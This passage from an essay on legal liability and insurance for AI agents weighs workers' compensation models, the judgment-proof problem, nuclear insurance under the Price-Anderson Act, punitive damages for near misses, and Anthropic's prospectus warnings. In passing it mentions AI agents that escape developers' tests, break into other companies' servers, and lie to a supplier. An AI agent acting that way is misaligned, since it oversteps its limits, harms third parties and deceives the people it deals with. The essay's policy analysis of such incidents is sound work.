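Several scholars would use different rules for different people or kinds of harm, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) also suggests combining approaches to liability for AI agents. The law and economics scholars Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose one such combination in *Liability for Robots II* (2022). Careless operators and careless victims would bear the losses they cause, and the manufacturer would pay for accidents that happen even when everyone is careful. This answers much of the objection about victims' care, and it makes the party best placed to do safety research pay for the remaining risk. It would still charge the developer for benefits that go to others.

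In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Catherine Sharkey of New York University combines lawsuits with regulation, using medical products as her model. A regulator approves them before sale, product liability claims later reveal dangers that it missed, and the regulator can then revise its rules. The scheme suits a technology whose dangers appear only in use, but it would do less about a model that escapes before anyone has approved or sold it.

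Others have borrowed from workers' compensation, which American states introduced in the early twentieth century. An injured employee receives medical costs and part of the lost wages regardless of fault, and in return gives up the right to sue the employer for more. Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Robert Rabin of Stanford adapted this bargain to self-driving cars in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). Under their proposal, once such cars were common enough, manufacturers would pay for all injuries arising from the cars' operation, and victims could not bring ordinary lawsuits against the manufacturers.

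Kyle Logue of the University of Michigan proposes borrowing from workers' compensation for some uses of AI. He argued earlier in *The Deterrence Case for Comprehensive Automaker Enterprise Liability* (2019) that carmakers should pay for the economic losses from every crash of their vehicles, including those driven by people. The carmaker would in effect become the insurer, and could charge less for safer cars and safer drivers. Because it would pay for every crash, it would have a reason to consider how much people drove as well as how safely.

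Such schemes work where accidents are frequent and fairly similar. A delivery robot that knocks people over causes injuries such as broken wrists, for which an administrator can set a standard payment. An agent that breaks into a company's servers may cause a loss of $5,000 or $50 million, and a fixed schedule would be wrong in both cases. Workers' compensation also covers people who already have a relationship with the employer, and it would be harder to draw up a similar bargain with everyone who owns a server. A compensation scheme therefore looks sensible for robots and perhaps for household agents, with strict liability for tests of dangerous skills and negligence for most other cases.

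### What the evidence says

Economists have studied how earlier liability rules affected safety, though none of their results concerns AI. The move to workers' compensation comes closest to an experiment, because American states made it at different times. James Chelius found in *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976) that deaths from machinery fell after the change, as one would expect if employers had begun to pay for accidents they could prevent. But Price Fishback found in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987) that fatal accidents in coal mines rose. Miners worked far from any supervisor and largely controlled their own safety, so insuring them may have weakened their own incentive to take care, which mattered most. Together, the results support the objection about victims' care where victims control the risk.

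Evidence from car insurance suggests that reducing liability can increase deaths. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that traffic deaths rose in states that adopted no-fault car insurance, which limited drivers' liability for the injuries they caused.

The effect on innovation seems to depend on how much liability there is and who bears it. Viscusi and Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared American industries and found that those with moderate liability costs tended to do more research, while those with very high costs did less. Galasso and Luo have since found that liability can both encourage and discourage innovation in medicine. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' liability, presumably because doctors had less need of safer equipment. Their *How Does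 Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?* (2022) examines the effects of a wave of suits against DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in a failed jaw implant. Suppliers became reluctant to sell materials for implants, and patents for new implants fell sharply, although the firms that designed implants had not become more liable.

The DuPont case is a reason to worry about making the model's developer ultimately liable for every claim. A developer supplies one ingredient to thousands of businesses whose products it has never seen, and if its liability were unlimited, it might refuse to supply the riskier businesses. The comparison is weaker for a developer's own tests, since nobody else controls them and no customer depends on buying them.

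Three measurements would help most in choosing between the two rules for those tests. The first is how often a well-guarded test still ends in harm. If it happens one time in a million, the residual risk in the example falls to $10 and the two rules hardly differ. The second is what the tests are worth to people who don't pay for them, which developers could estimate by counting the flaws that others repaired as a result. The third is how many tests developers would drop if they had to pay, and which ones. Developers hold most of these figures. A law requiring them to report every escape and the number of tests they had run would provide the first.

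## Nuclear power's liability scheme and losses too large to pay

Strict liability can make a developer pay for the harm it causes only up to the amount the developer has. Suppose a company trains a model that has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the company can pay at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected payment is only $100 million. Other people bear the remaining $9.9 billion of expected harm, and the company has no financial reason to take it into account.

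A company that could cause losses larger than its assets is judgment-proof, like an AI agent with an empty account. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000. Such people take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. In one of his examples, an electricity company builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company has only $100 million to lose.

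This problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the AI company could halve the risk by spending $80 million. The precaution would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so a court would require it. Under strict liability, it would reduce the company's expected payout only from $100 million to $50 million, so the company would skip it. Under negligence, a company that took the precaution would owe nothing, so it would spend the $80 million to save the full $100 million. But if the precaution cost $1 billion, the company would skip it under either rule, even though it would prevent expected harm worth five times its cost.

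### Compulsory insurance

Legislators can require anyone who does something dangerous to insure against the harm, as most American states require of car owners. A company that pays a fair premium pays for the expected harm in advance, whatever its assets. How insurance affects the company's care depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell imagined a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less, since its own $200 million is no longer at risk. A company insuring AI developers could check whether monitoring software was running, but would find it much harder to judge how staff would respond to an alert like the one OpenAI's team received on 27 June.

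Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that both this requirement and compulsory liability insurance may exclude people with little money whose activity is worthwhile. A start-up that could easily pay for the expected harm from its AI agent might never have enough to cover the worst case.

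Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and hope that insurers would charge less to developers who met safety standards. They accept that the worst losses, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, may be too large to insure. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, together held roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024, so a law that required $1 trillion of cover would amount to a ban on those uses.

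### How American reactors are insured

The US Congress faced a version of this problem in the 1950s. Insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, and the companies that built reactors did not want to continue without protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million. For large reactors, Congress has since replaced the government's share with money from the industry. The amounts below are from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

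| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Payments after an accident | All operators, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | All operators, up to 5 per cent more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed sum |

The first three layers total a little over $16 billion. An operator pays about $1.1 million a year for the insurance on a site with one reactor. It pays nothing towards the second layer unless an accident somewhere causes more than $500 million of damage.

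The Act also channels costs to the operator. If a faulty valve caused an accident, victims could sue the valve's maker, but the operator's cover would pay. Most other countries with nuclear power go further and make the operator the only party anyone can sue. Channelling spares victims the work of finding out which of many companies was to blame. For AI agents, it would settle whether the developer, deployer or user pays, though legislators would first have to choose one of them. The developer is the obvious choice when an agent escapes from the developer's own test, but a less obvious one when a customer has given the agent wide permissions and a vague goal.

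The largest claims so far followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action for economic loss. Litigation continued until 2003 and brought the total to about $71 million. In the Act's first 43 years, nuclear insurers paid $151 million in claims, according to the American Nuclear Society. No accident has yet required payments from the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

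### The argument over the cap

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators keep the income from their plants but do not bear the largest losses. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation and cleaning up outside the Fukushima plant at about ¥13.5 trillion, well over $100 billion. The American scheme would cover less than a sixth of that. Economists' estimates of the cap's value to operators vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell estimated about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, and the Congressional Budget Office about $600,000 in 2008. The value depends on the chance of an accident worse than any the United States has had.

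Defenders reply that without the cap there would be no plants and no cover. A federal court found in the 1970s that two plants in the Carolinas would probably not have been finished without the Act, and the Supreme Court relied on that finding when it upheld the cap in 1978. Removing a cap also does not ensure that an operator can pay. Japanese law sets no limit on an operator's liability, but the company that owned the Fukushima plant could not pay, and the state had to take control of the company.

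Both arguments have some force for reactors. Victims lose from the cap only if an uncapped operator could have paid more than the pool does, and a small utility probably couldn't. But the scheme does little to punish the operator responsible. All large reactors are charged equally for the second layer (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the company that had the accident owes no more per reactor than its most careful rival. It has other reasons to be careful, since it would lose an expensive plant and could lose its operating licence. An AI developer whose agent wrecked a stranger's servers would keep its model, so it lacks the incentive that comes from risking its own plant.

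If the cap is a subsidy, a capped AI developer would run too many risky tests, and legislators who offered a cap should at least charge for it. The argument that an industry needs a cap to get started is weaker for AI than it was for reactors, because reactor builders in the 1950s were reluctant to start without protection, while AI developers have started without a cap and show no sign of stopping. The compulsory insurance and the pool are therefore the parts of the Price-Anderson Act worth copying. Legislators could require developers to buy as much insurance as they can get and leave them liable for any losses above that amount.

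A pool would still be hard to build. Six frontier developers would each have to contribute about $2.7 billion to match the reactor operators' $16 billion. One flaw in a widely used model could also cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, while reactor accidents are mostly independent of one another. Every American reactor operator must join the nuclear scheme, but a foreign developer or someone who has downloaded an open-weight model could easily stay out of an AI pool.

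### Charging for the near miss

Gabriel Weil proposes charging AI developers for the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster before one happens, because a company could not pay for it afterward. When a smaller accident reveals that risk, courts would add punitive damages, which the developer could still pay.

A simple formula gives the idea. Let *p* be the chance of the disaster, *L* the loss, *A* the most the company could pay, and *n* the number of smaller cases it can expect to lose in court. The extra award in each case should be

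*p*(*L* − *A*) / *n*.

For the company above, the unpayable part of the expected harm is 1 per cent of $990 billion, or $9.9 billion. If it can expect to lose 30 smaller cases, they should carry an average of $330 million each in punitive damages. The company then faces liability for the whole expected harm while it is still solvent. Weil would put more of the sum on accidents that a developer can prevent only by making its systems safer in general, and less on those it can prevent with a quick patch.

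The scheme can fail when smaller cases are rare. If the company had only an even chance of losing one, the award would have to be $19.8 billion, which it could not pay either. The method works for dangers that give many small warnings, and the break-ins of 2026 suggest that escaping agents may be such a danger.

The estimate of *p* is the weakest part, because experts on AI risk disagree about the chance of disaster by more than a factor of 100. If a jury believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the award would fall from $330 million to $3.3 million.

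Weil's proposal also conflicts with American law. Punitive damages ordinarily require malice or recklessness, as in the Tesla case, and Weil would award them against developers who showed neither. Legislators could change that requirement, but they would have less freedom over the size of the award. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and an award of $330 million on top of $1 million in compensation far exceeds that ratio. The Court has allowed exceptions for harm that nearly happened. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages over a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not in the case, which would include nearly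 everyone an AI disaster would hurt. A penalty fixed in advance by statute and paid to the state would probably be safer from constitutional challenge.

A claimant also needs a valid claim before a court can award punitive damages. If Hugging Face could not recover its clean-up costs in negligence, it could not recover punitive damages either. Some states, including California and New York, also bar insurers from paying punitive damages. Those states would have to change their rules for insurers to take on liability for near misses, as Weil and colleagues expect them to.

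### What insurers cover now

More than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI currently comes from policies that do not mention it, according to a report cited in Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* Insurers call this "silent AI". If the café chain's purchasing agent lied to a roaster, the chain would claim on its ordinary liability policy, and its insurer might dispute whether the policy applied. Such disputes are likely to become common. One in five insurance professionals told the broker Gallagher in 2026 that their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

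Some insurers have begun to exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. Anat Lior, who teaches law and advises an insurer, told Douglas that she does not expect exclusions to spread as they did in the early years of cyber insurance, because AI is in almost everything businesses do. An insurer that excluded all of it would have little left to sell. This argument seems right for a doctor who uses AI to read scans, but it is less convincing for agents with access to other people's systems, because an insurer could exclude those agents separately.

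New insurance policies are filling part of the gap. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling AI liability cover through the Lloyd's market in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure AI agents, has them audited against a published standard before insuring them. Shavell's argument calls for this kind of observation, although an audit can only test behaviour that the auditors think of.

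All American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but nuclear operators have to buy a special policy from American Nuclear Insurers whose coverage closely matches that exclusion. A business whose policy excludes AI can go without AI coverage, and if its system then causes harm, there may be no insurer or business able to pay the victim.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe these risks in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In it, the company said that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI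 Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Insurance has already failed to cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has promised some indemnities with no upper limit (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

Anthropic told investors that customers and users might sue over what its autonomous agents do, and that its contracts' limits on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* lists other questions the company called unsettled, including whether an agent's actions are a product or a service and when they bind the business that deployed it. Even an enforceable limit would not apply to claims by a third party, such as Hugging Face, that never signed the contract.

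Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus because shareholders may sue over one they left out, so these warnings are not forecasts. Anthropic's list was still unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus.

Anthropic also said that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage its business, even if its own models were not involved. Reactor operators were in the same position in 1979, when the accident at one company's plant, Three Mile Island, threatened them all. Before the end of that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect every member's plants.
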